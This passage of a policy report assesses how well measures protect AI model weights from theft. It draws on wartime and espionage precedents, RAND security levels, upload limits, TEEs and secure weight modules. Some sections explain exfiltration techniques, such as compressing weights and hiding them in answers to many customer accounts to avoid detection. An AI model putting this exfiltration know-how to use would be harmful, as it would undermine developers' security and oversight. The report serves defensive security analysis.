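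The philosopher Toby Ord makes a broader version of this argument in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He argues that securing the weights becomes less important if models increasingly get their best results by using a lot of computation on each task. Someone who steals such a model but can't afford that much computation will get worse results from it than the owner does. The Firefox test suggests that a thief could already easily afford the computation for some dangerous tasks. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* also estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls about thirteenfold a year, so a task that costs $1 million today might cost less than $80,000 in a year. Ord's argument therefore holds best for the tasks that are hardest at the time.

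### How far chip controls limit a thief

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. These controls can't prevent a state from running a few hundred copies of a stolen model. China already has tens of thousands of suitable chips at Horinger alone.

Export controls appear to limit how much computing power China would have to run stolen weights. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Huawei is short of *high-bandwidth memory*, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) argue in *How far behind Nvidia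 is Huawei?* that export controls hold back the methods that would help Huawei most, and they expect it to remain behind in 2030.

Smuggling finished chips is a more direct way around the controls. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At an assumed $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, or more than 9,000 eight-chip servers. This is far more than running a few copies of a model requires, and about as many chips as a large data centre holds, but still well short of the half a million or more needed for ten million agents.

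Renting may be a bigger gap. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese customers' use of foreign cloud services equals about a million H100s in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to China and apparently don't tell the US government either, so the figure can only be approximate. It also notes that there is no cap on how much a customer may rent.

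A thief might hesitate to put stolen weights on a foreign company's computers, where the provider or an intelligence agency could find them. Chinese companies could instead move their ordinary work to rented chips abroad, which would free their domestic chips for the stolen model.

Washington could also loosen the limit by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. At 01.me's rate, those chips would run more than five million agents.

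This evidence suggests that the controls give some protection against a state that wants to compete with the owner across a whole economy or in AI research, but almost none against a gang or a spy agency with a narrow purpose. Two kinds of data would make this conclusion much firmer. Cloud companies could report how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. A developer could also give the same leading model to teams of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 agents and compare how much they achieve on the same tasks in cyber defence and AI research. If 1,000 agents did nearly as well as 100,000, a shortage of chips would protect the owner much less than Heim and Greenblatt expect.

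## Protections that acted after the object was lost

Chip controls limit a thief by withholding the chips that a stolen model needs, much as shortages of alloys and machine tools slowed earlier copiers. Owners have also protected the devices themselves. Some refused to take a device anywhere it could be lost, and some tried to destroy it at the last minute. Others stored part of the secret elsewhere, disabled the device remotely or sabotaged it before the thief arrived.

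### Keeping the magnetron at home

In 1942 Britain had to decide whether to let its bombers carry the *cavity magnetron* over Germany. This vacuum tube produced powerful radio waves about ten centimetres long, while earlier British airborne radar used waves of 1.5 metres. An antenna small enough for an aircraft can focus shorter waves into a much narrower beam, so the magnetron made it possible to build H2S, a radar that showed bomber crews a rough map of the ground. But some of the bombers would be shot down, and German engineers would sooner or later obtain a magnetron.

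The astronomer Bernard Lovell, who led the work on H2S, recalled in filmed interviews for the website Web of Stories that his team was at first forbidden to use a magnetron. It had to use a *klystron*, another source of radio waves, because a crew could destroy a klystron and its principles were already well known. Lovell said the team eventually persuaded Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, that H2S would never work with a klystron, and the klystron version was dropped. Even then, according to another of the interviews, the first fourteen aircraft could not fly over enemy territory until the Russians held the line of the Volga.

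The air force first used H2S radar in a raid at the end of January 1943. Within days a Stirling bomber carrying it crashed near Rotterdam. Bauer (2009), in *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology*, traces the German response through the minutes of the committee that studied the wreckage. The committee first met on 22 February. Within about a month, engineers had a British set working again, with German parts replacing the broken ones. Bauer infers from the minutes of 17 March that the electronics company Telefunken had by then made and tested a copy of the magnetron. On 1 June the committee saw the first of a small series of copied radars, which had only German valves and needed a few more days of wiring.

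The Germans also built Naxos, a simple receiver that detected H2S transmissions. The navy was operating five by 19 May, fifteen weeks after the crash, though Bauer thinks these were for trials. In October a Naxos on a test tower picked up bombers 180 to 200 kilometres away. H2S now revealed the position of the aircraft carrying it, and in July 1944 a senior British signals officer recommended leaving H2S off until the bombers were within 40 miles of enemy territory.

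Mass production took much longer. The committee was short of crystal detectors, magnets, test equipment and engineers. In the summer of 1943 one factory was making ten magnetrons a week, but Allied bombers destroyed it, and for the rest of the year Telefunken could supply only about five a month. By the middle of 1944 the Luftwaffe and navy had received about 35 sets of Berlin A, a smaller German radar based on H2S. Bauer estimates that Germany eventually built 500, of which perhaps 100 were in operation when the war ended.

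Lovell, in *My paper on the story of the magnetron*, estimates that secrecy delayed the use of the new radar by six months. This made little difference to the bombers, which had other navigation aids, but Lovell calculates that the aircraft hunting German submarines could have saved nearly a million tons of merchant shipping if they had received the radar six months earlier. Lovell admits that this is "just calculation".

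The British also had less of a secret to protect than they thought. In *A secret report by Hackenberg on the cavity magnetron*, Lovell describes how a young Telefunken engineer collected the wreckage and wrote in February 1943 that the magnetron was a copy of a Russian patent. Lovell later obtained the Russian papers and found that a laboratory in Leningrad had built a similar device in the 1930s. The engineer told Lovell that Hitler had ordered them to ignore the magnetron and continue with their existing equipment. If that is right, the Germans had mainly lacked a reason to develop the magnetron until the crash gave them one.

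### Using the proximity fuze only at sea

Kevin Allen reports for Warfare History Network that the Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, banned the use of the *proximity fuze* anywhere an enemy could recover it. The fuze contained a tiny radio set that exploded a shell when it came near its target, so gunners no longer had to hit an aircraft or guess when the shell would reach it. The Combined Chiefs acted because senior American air officers, including Henry Arnold, the head of the air forces, feared that the Germans would copy the fuze and use it against Allied bombers.

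Ships could still use the proximity fuze, because shells that missed sank into the sea, where the enemy could not recover them. The cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive-bomber near Guadalcanal on 5 January 1943, which NavWeaps, a naval history website, counts as the fuze's first kill. The Allies did not approve it for use against land targets in continental Europe until October 1944, 21 months later, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. German troops collected fragments during the Battle of the Bulge that winter, but German engineers had not managed to reconstruct the fuze by the end of the war.

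The Germans might have found the fuze easier to defeat than to copy. WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo* describes how Winfield Salisbury, an expert on radar jamming at Harvard, built a jammer in two weeks that set off the shells about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, kept the result even more secret than the fuze because he feared that the armed forces would never use a weapon so easy to defeat. Salisbury was working for the Americans, whereas a German engineer would first have had to work out from the fragments what the fuze did. Still, Salisbury's speed suggests that the ban did more to prevent a countermeasure than a copy.

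For those 21 months, Allied armies in Europe fought without one of their best weapons, but the delay gave manufacturers time to expand. One of them, Crosley, eventually made 16,500 fuzes a day, so the Allies could use them in large numbers as soon as the ban ended. The war in Europe lasted only seven more months. Had it lasted years, the Germans would probably have reconstructed the fuze or jammed it.

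### Destroying equipment at the last minute

The British worried about the magnetron partly because it was so hard to destroy. Ciardiello explains in *E1189 development* that the copper block containing the cavities, which set the wavelength, was also the tube's outer casing. This let heat escape, but it also made the most revealing part the sturdiest. An engineer could still see the shape of the cavities in a damaged copper block, whereas glass would shatter in a crash.

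The crew of the *Pueblo*, the intelligence ship that North Korea seized in 1968, had far more to destroy. According to Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025), the ship carried 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment, and the NSA estimated that up to 80 per cent had been compromised. The crew had damaged only 5 per cent of the electronic equipment beyond repair. The National Security Archive blames this partly on the ship's inadequate equipment for destroying classified material.

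American crews were no better prepared 33 years later. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with an EP-3E, a US Navy aircraft that intercepts radio signals. The damaged aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan 29 minutes later, and its crew of 24 left it about 25 minutes after that. The EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team's *EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2001) concluded that the crew had had enough time to throw all the sensitive material overboard.

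Only one crew member had taken part in a destruction drill in flight. There was no shredder on board, and the crew had to use a dull 16-inch hatchet on the computers. They smashed the easy-to-reach displays but left the tougher signal processors intact. Someone used a metal box of codes as a hammer until it burst open and scattered its contents. Some of the crew expected to come down in the sea, so they stowed one of the two most sensitive computers, a laptop, without damaging it.

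When the United States got the laptop back, its hard drives were in pieces. The team concluded that Chinese technicians had copied the drives and then shattered them. The laptop held programs for analysing intercepted signals, with their source code and tutorials. The team rated the damage to American tactical eavesdropping on China as medium, which meant the United States could recover with a concerted effort. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) quotes the historian Jeffrey Richelson as saying the incident may not have been a seismic loss of intelligence.

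Trying to destroy the material also made the emergency worse. In their hurry, crew members destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists, and they cut themselves off until after landing by disabling the secure radios. But they threw out about 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks, and they electronically erased the keys in all 16 cipher devices left on board. The team considered this erasure completely effective, and recommended encrypting laptops because a crew may not have time to destroy them.

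### Keeping the key apart from the machine

The same team rated the damage to American cipher systems as low, because the designers had assumed that an enemy would eventually capture the machines. The KW-7, one of the machines on the *Pueblo*, was meant for forward units likely to lose some, according to Crypto Museum. An enemy who captured one still needed the key to read its messages.

NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* describes how some of the ship's keys worked. The operator inserted a card punched with a pattern of holes. Pins made contact through the holes and in effect rewired the machine, and a new card changed the wiring at least once a day. After a capture, the agency could therefore protect future messages by sending out new cards, without replacing the machines.

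Distributing new keys takes time, especially if they are on paper. On 24 January 1968, the day after the seizure, NSA told users to stop using the *Pueblo*'s keys, and it finished replacing the reserve keys by 1 March. In 2001 it replaced all but one of the EP-3E's keys within 15 hours. The last, a worldwide key for the satellite navigation system GPS, took 11 days to replace because it had 250,000 users. China might have been able to read some messages from 31 March and 1 April, if it had recorded them and could piece together the paper keys that the crew had torn up. There was little traffic on those two days because they were a weekend.

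Replacing keys protects messages, but an adversary can still use the captured machine's design to build better machines of its own. American officials quoted in DVIDS's *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* called the probable loss of the *Pueblo*'s cipher designs "a major intelligence coup without parallel in modern history". North Korea changed its communications security after the capture, which made its messages harder to intercept, but nobody has shown that it used the American designs.

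So many units depended on the KW-7 that the NSA kept it after 1968, issuing a modified version and relying on the daily keys to keep it secure. John Walker defeated this protection by selling the keys. Station HYPO reports that he also promptly sold the Soviets a copy of the manual describing the modifications. His partner, Jerry Whitworth, photographed more manuals and key lists. Unredacted's *The USS Pueblo* (2013) dates the ring's sales of ciphers from 1967 to the mid-1980s. If the Soviets received the *Pueblo*'s machines, their continued purchases suggest that the machines were not enough on their own.

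### Locking stolen tractors

After Russian forces occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol in March 2022, soldiers took 27 machines, including combine harvesters and tractors, from a John Deere dealership. Fylyppov and Lister report in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that the machines traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, but the thieves couldn't use any of them because the machines had been locked remotely.

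This well-known story has limited documentation. It came from one Ukrainian businessman, whom DW describes as CNN's unnamed source. *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) reports that only some of the equipment was disabled. Neither account specifies how long the machines stayed locked. Thieves could still sell them for parts or pay a technician to bypass the lock. Remote locking also puts honest customers at risk, because anyone who takes control of the system can disable their tractors too.

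### Feeding a thief bad technology

In the early 1980s Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, revealed how the Soviet Union was collecting Western technology. The KGB had set up a directorate for this in 1970, with an operating arm called Line X (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). The American official Gus Weiss then organised a campaign to feed the Soviets misleading technical information. An owner who knows what a thief is looking for can plant a version with a hidden fault, which the thief may not discover until it fails in use.

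The most famous result, a huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982, may never have happened. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote in a 2004 book that sabotaged software caused it. Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013) found no primary source or American government document about the explosion and relied largely on Reed's recollections. Reed described an explosion visible from space, yet there were no known casualties and the Soviet public apparently never heard of it. The Moscow Times' *Farewell Dossier Wrong in a Big Way* disputes the story, and Schneier (2020), in *Story of Gus Weiss*, doubts whether there was an explosion.

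Sabotage might also slow a thief by making every stolen item suspect. Reed, quoted in The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage Helped Crush Soviet Economy*, said this was the aim of the whole operation. Such a delay is plausible because engineers who distrust their sources have to test everything before using it. But Reed gives no example of a Soviet project that was delayed this way, and any estimate of the delay's length would be a guess. A planted fault could also injure people who had nothing to do with the theft.

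### Which measures bought time

Separate keys come first because their protection has no fixed end as long as they stay secret, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the owner's own assessments. Withholding has the clearest dates. There is no clear evidence of how long the other three protections delayed anyone.

| Measure, by documented delay | Delay | Is there an equivalent for model weights? |
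|---|---|---|
| Keeping the key apart | Indefinite while the keys are secret, and none against a buyer of Walker's keys | Yes, a developer can encrypt the weights and store the key elsewhere, but the chips must decrypt them to run the model. |
| Withholding from use | 21 months for the fuze over land, about 6 for the magnetron | Partly, since a developer can keep a model off devices that might be captured, but a thief can still steal it from a data centre. |
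| Remote disabling | Unknown, from one second-hand report | Only if the weights are locked inside a device that the owner can still reach. |
| Destruction on capture | None shown for equipment, though erased keys were unrecoverable | Only for a captured device that can erase its own memory, because deleting the owner's file leaves the thief's copy intact. |
| Deception | None shown | Possibly, as a developer could plant a faulty weight file, but a thief could test it against the model on sale. |

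The top two measures were also burdensome. Britain may have lost merchant ships to gain its six months, and the NSA had to keep supplying every user with fresh keys while the machines were in service. A developer that withholds a model gives up revenue from it. One that encrypts the weights has to protect the key from its own staff as well as from outsiders, because an insider like Walker could sell it.

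## Protecting weights in data centres and in devices that can be captured

Guards, walls and a separate network can protect weights in a data centre. A drone that comes down behind enemy lines has none of these, so its maker has to assume that somebody will take it apart. Developers therefore try mainly to keep weights from leaving the data centre, while device makers try to ensure that a captor gets nothing useful from the device.

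### RAND's five security levels

In its 2024 report, RAND grades the protection of weights on five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Should stop most attacks by | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor logins, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
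| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading states' hackers in their routine operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight are probably feasible only for leading state hackers. Strong protection against one does little against the others, so a developer that encrypts its main copy but leaves a backup unprotected gains very little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* raises a similar problem with *checkpoints*, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training in case a run crashes. Existing data-centre standards don't adequately cover them.

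The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, has since begun to set out what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The first draft, from March 2026, is mainly for developers close to automating AI research. It would keep the weights in *weight enclaves*, isolated groups of computers that each occupy a single site and run only software that the developer has tested and signed. Researchers would work on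 a larger network that surrounds the enclaves and has no outside connections. The buildings would follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including a ban on wireless devices.

A developer couldn't serve the public from this network, and would have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. Moving files this way might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare. The Task Force wants developers to be able, from 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

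A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that SL5 sites of this kind can be built today with proven technology. They would use *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction. But the sites would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

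### Where developers stand

Outsiders have only rough evidence of which level each developer has reached. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate, now eighteen months old, that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few might have started on SL4, and some were much further behind. Also in May 2025, Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its newest model, including limits on outgoing data. This protection, roughly equivalent to SL3, was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state hackers.

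SL5 still seemed some way off in 2026. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the Task Force's draft, and its target of 2028 or 2029 suggests that neither company had reached SL5. A developer that thought it had would also struggle to check, because according to Gekker and colleagues, no commercial testing service can fully imitate the most capable states.

Staffing may be as hard a problem as the technology. Thiergart said that government security clearances take too long for AI companies, which employ many foreign engineers, and that dividing up information as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed even about the milder measure of limiting how many people have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts that number to a few dozen at most, while others thought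 this unnecessary or impractical.

The American standards agency NIST has drafted security guidance for AI data centres. It would be voluntary for private companies, but a law firm's note, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, points out that NIST publications have often become part of what regulators expect.

### Limits on outgoing data

The size of a weight file makes it slow to steal over a network. If a thief can get only one gigabyte a day out of the data centre, a two-terabyte file takes 2,000 days to send, or about five and a half years. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) gives this example and suggests having a language model check outgoing data. Ordinary answers would pass because the model would score them as plausible text, while numbers from a weight file would score as gibberish. The developer could then allow a small amount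 of data to leave unchecked each day.

Limiting all outgoing data is much harder, because customers need their answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day, which is about the size of a leading model. A limit just high enough for customers would therefore let the whole model out in about a day. A commenter on the paper suggests 1 to 10 terabytes both for the daily text from a single data centre and for the size of a model, and notes that a February 2026 Anthropic report mentions "multi-terabyte model weights".

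One solution is to compress the answers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes running a weaker model, whose theft the developer could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected data centre. Both copies make the same predictions about what the strong model will write next, so the data centre only has to send out enough information to correct the wrong ones, and the outside copy can rebuild the full answer. Greenblatt thought this might shrink the text a hundredfold. The developer could also keep the strong model's intermediate reasoning inside, since customers often don't need to see it.

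Suppose a developer with a two-terabyte model sends out a terabyte of text a day. A thief who took over all this traffic would need two days to send out the weights. If the developer compressed its answers a hundredfold, it could limit outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, and the thief would need 200 days. In practice the thief would need longer, because customers would soon complain if they stopped getting proper answers. But the limit has to apply to the data centre as a whole. If it applied to each of 10,000 servers instead, the thief would need to send only 200 megabytes from each.

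Greenblatt, who claimed no expertise in security, gave this approach about a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that thieves would have to get past the data centre's physical security, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and seriously harm legitimate use. A limit on network traffic also can't stop an employee from walking out with a drive, or an intruder from running the model inside the data centre and taking only the answers.

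### Compressing the stolen file

A thief can use compression too. Brown, Rivera and colleagues report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that thieves could shrink weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality. That would cut the 2,000 days in Karvonen's example to between 20 and 125 days. Companies that run models usually compress them no more than fourfold, because they need the compressed model to run efficiently. A thief can accept more damage and repair the model later with further training, which costs far less than training it from scratch.

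The lower figure has better support than the higher one. It comes from a model with 1.5 billion weights, which the researchers compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, strictly a fourteenfold reduction. After repair, the model scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, down from 56.5. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, fell from 70.5 to 48.5, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might withstand 160-fold compression, because the weights changed very little, but they lacked the resources to test how well the compressed model worked.

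These ratios assume that the owner stores each weight in 16 bits. If the two-terabyte file instead holds two trillion eight-bit weights, the ratios would halve and the thief would need 250 or 40 days.

Brown and colleagues also modelled the risk of getting caught. They assumed that a thief would smuggle out 1.8 trillion weights in the model's answers to 200,000 customer accounts, with a 0.1 per cent chance of detection each day. If the answers contain only text, by their formula the theft takes 6,000 days for the full file and about 188 days after 32-fold compression. Compression therefore raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If each customer also receives one picture a day, the theft takes 118 days without compression and less than four with it. The daily risk of detection is a guess, and it would probably rise with the amount of data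 the thief sent.

The paper tests three defences. One is to train the model further to make its weights harder to compress. This made compression only 3 to 10 per cent less effective, which would extend 20 days to 22 at most.

Another defence is to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. But a thief can convert the pieces back to a standard arrangement. Brown and colleagues easily recovered one layer of a model protected this way, although recovering the whole model seemed much harder.

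They prefer the third defence, a *forensic watermark*. This is a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where the developer made a particular copy. Brown and colleagues could add one to a layer in a tenth of a second. They could still read it without errors after training the model further, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately.

A watermark can help the owner of a model prove that a copy is stolen, find out which server leaked it and take legal action, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the copy. It could also narrow down the date of the theft, which has often been impossible. But the watermark is in the weights, not the answers, so the owner needs the stolen file to read it. The owner can easily get the file after a public leak, but is unlikely to get it if a spy agency keeps it to itself.

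### Drones, phones and customers' servers

Both armies in Ukraine recover each other's drones, and some of these carry models that recognise targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for targets without a pilot. It uses a small Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board, and navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. The published details are mostly about the drone's parts, and do not show whether anyone has extracted its model.

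A captor may not have much use for those weights anyway, because good models for recognising vehicles are freely available. It could gain more by testing which vehicles the captured drone fails to recognise and disguising its own accordingly. It would need a working drone for this, but it wouldn't have to extract the weights.

There are better figures for phones. In 2021 Zhichuang Sun and colleagues published a study of 46,753 Android apps, of which 1,468 ran machine-learning models on the phone. They found that 41 per cent of these apps didn't protect their models at all, so anyone could copy them from the app's installation files. Using fairly simple techniques, they also extracted models from 66 per cent of the apps that did protect them. The study is five years old, and the models were small ones for narrow tasks. But larger models have leaked in a similar way. In 2024, hobbyists found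 the weights of Gemini Nano, Google's smallest Gemini model, in a test version of Chrome and posted them online.

Servers at customers' sites can hold much more capable models. Google offers Gemini for customers' own data centres, which appeals to banks and governments that don't want their data to leave their premises. The developer depends on the customer's security and staff to protect the weights. Mistral lost control of Miqu through an employee of one of its customers.

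### Trusted execution environments

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a chip meant to keep code and data secret even from whoever operates the machine, including while the chip works with decrypted weights. The chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software. It receives the key to the weights only after proving this, and it decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

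According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to offer this protection. In a 2024 test by Jianwei Zhu and colleagues, it slowed an H100 by less than 7 per cent on most typical chatbot queries. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all see the technology as essential for protecting their most capable models.

In 2025 several teams of academics with physical access to servers defeated the leading manufacturers' trusted execution environments, using equipment that cost about $1,000 or less. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial manufacturers generally don't claim to protect against physical attacks. This weakness is less serious in a guarded data centre, where an attacker would first have to reach the machine. Someone who has captured a device already has physical access and can spend months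 on the attack.

Designs for small devices can have the same weakness. *Tessera* (2026) describes a way to run a model at close to full speed while keeping its weights encrypted in the device's memory. It doesn't cover attacks that work out secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. The design also doesn't check whether the encrypted weights have been altered, so someone could capture a device, change its weights and return it, which could make it misidentify what it sees.

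### Secure weight modules

Banks protect their cryptographic keys with *hardware security modules*, sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it. Gekker and colleagues propose a similar device for AI models, a *secure weight module*. It would answer questions but have no command for copying the weights. It would also have no operating system to attack, whereas a trusted execution environment relies on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromised any one of them could expose the weights.

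Inside the module, the weights would be stored in write-once memory, separate from the memory for questions and answers. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything except run the model. If someone tried to open the casing, the module would detect the attempt and erase its contents.

A bank's module contains a fairly simple chip, but one that protects model weights would need something close to a full AI chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies heat as one difficulty, because AI chips produce far more of it than ordinary chips and the casing has to let it out without giving an attacker a way in.

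Nobody has built a complete module yet. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and they expect the full module to take several years. They suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation.

A captor could also keep using the module itself. The owner could prevent this by designing the module to stop working unless it regularly receives permission, but a drone can't rely on a connection when the enemy is jamming its radio.

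*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. In one, the weights work properly only on a particular chip, which the system recognises by tiny manufacturing differences. In the other, the manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors. Both would make a model harder to copy, but neither would stop a captor from using a device that still worked. If the weights were built in, the developer would also have to make new chips whenever it updated the model.

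### Preventing loss and limiting use

Most data-centre measures only prevent loss. To limit use after a theft, a measure has to be part of what the thief takes, or it has to make the weights unusable without something the owner still controls, such as a key.

| Measure | Prevents loss or limits use? | Cost in speed or convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Prevents loss | The developer can't serve the public from it, and large files have to travel on drives |
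| Limit on outgoing data | Prevents or slows loss over the network | Compressing answers takes extra work and may delay them, and pictures and video are harder to fit under the limit |
| Fewer people with access | Prevents loss through insiders | Research may slow down |
| Trusted execution environment | Prevents loss to many software attacks, and limits use of a captured device by an unskilled captor | Less than 7 per cent slower in one test, and faults are harder to diagnose |
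| Memory that erases itself | Limits use after capture | A false alarm disables the owner's device |
| Secure weight module | Prevents copying, and limits use if it needs the owner's permission | Target of less than 10 per cent slower, and harder to repair and update |
| Forensic watermark | Neither, but identifies a stolen copy | Almost none |

### How to test whether a measure buys time

Companies already hire *red teams*, friendly attackers who look for weaknesses. Gekker and colleagues write that companies often underfund these teams and forbid the more aggressive tactics. A list of the weaknesses a team finds also doesn't show how long a determined thief would need to steal the weights.

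A better test would use a large open-weight model as a decoy, because losing it would do no harm. The developer would set up two copies of the same system, one with the measure and one without, and ask several equally skilled teams to attack each. The teams would start with an insider's password and a full description of the system, because a leading state might well have both. Each team would continue until it had a copy that matched the original's test scores, or until a year had passed. The difference in the typical number of days between the two systems would be the delay the measure caused. A leading state would probably be faster than any of the teams, so the test might overestimate how long it would take to gain access.

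For drones and servers, the teams would receive devices that were identical except that only some had the protection. The developer would record when each team first got the device to do its normal job and when the team first got the model running on another machine. If a secure module delayed the first task by only an afternoon but the second by years, it would keep an enemy from copying the model but not from using the captured drone.

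## How long a stolen model would stay worth having

Protection only has to last as long as the model is worth stealing. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that to be a few months at most, because rivals soon catch up and some of them give their models away. The ones that do are mostly Chinese. DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM) all publish the weights of their leading models, so measuring how far Chinese models lag is nearly the same as measuring how far free models lag.

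### How far behind the alternatives are

Epoch AI and CAISI, an AI testing centre within NIST, both compare models much as an examiner might compare students who sat different exams. In CAISI's version, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). This probability is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it rises with ability. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

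Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this kind of index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months, slightly more than Epoch AI had found the previous October.

The four-month figure is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI finds that the best models gain 14 points a year on the index, so the average gap of eight points is about seven months of progress. The two estimates differ partly because progress comes in jumps. In Epoch AI's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched OpenAI's GPT-5 exactly eight months after GPT-5 came out, but less than five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had overtaken GPT-5, and either period could count as the lag.

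The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind, while the tests DeepSeek published suggested about two months. DeepSeek's model scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three mathematics contests, but on abstract puzzles from a private collection it scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but it had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily train a model for questions they haven't seen.

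Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July, reopened the argument about how far Chinese models trail American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), put it about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards coding and office tasks, but about five months behind on Epoch AI's. It was further behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it was nearly as good at hacking as American models, so a gap in one skill can evidently close quickly.

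Some well-known estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models are percentages, which don't convert into months. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a website where people vote between two models' answers, and in March Anthropic's best model led DeepSeek's by 79 points. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61 per cent of the time. That figure may understate the difference in ability, because many everyday questions are too easy to separate good models from the best.

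| Estimate | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 on average |
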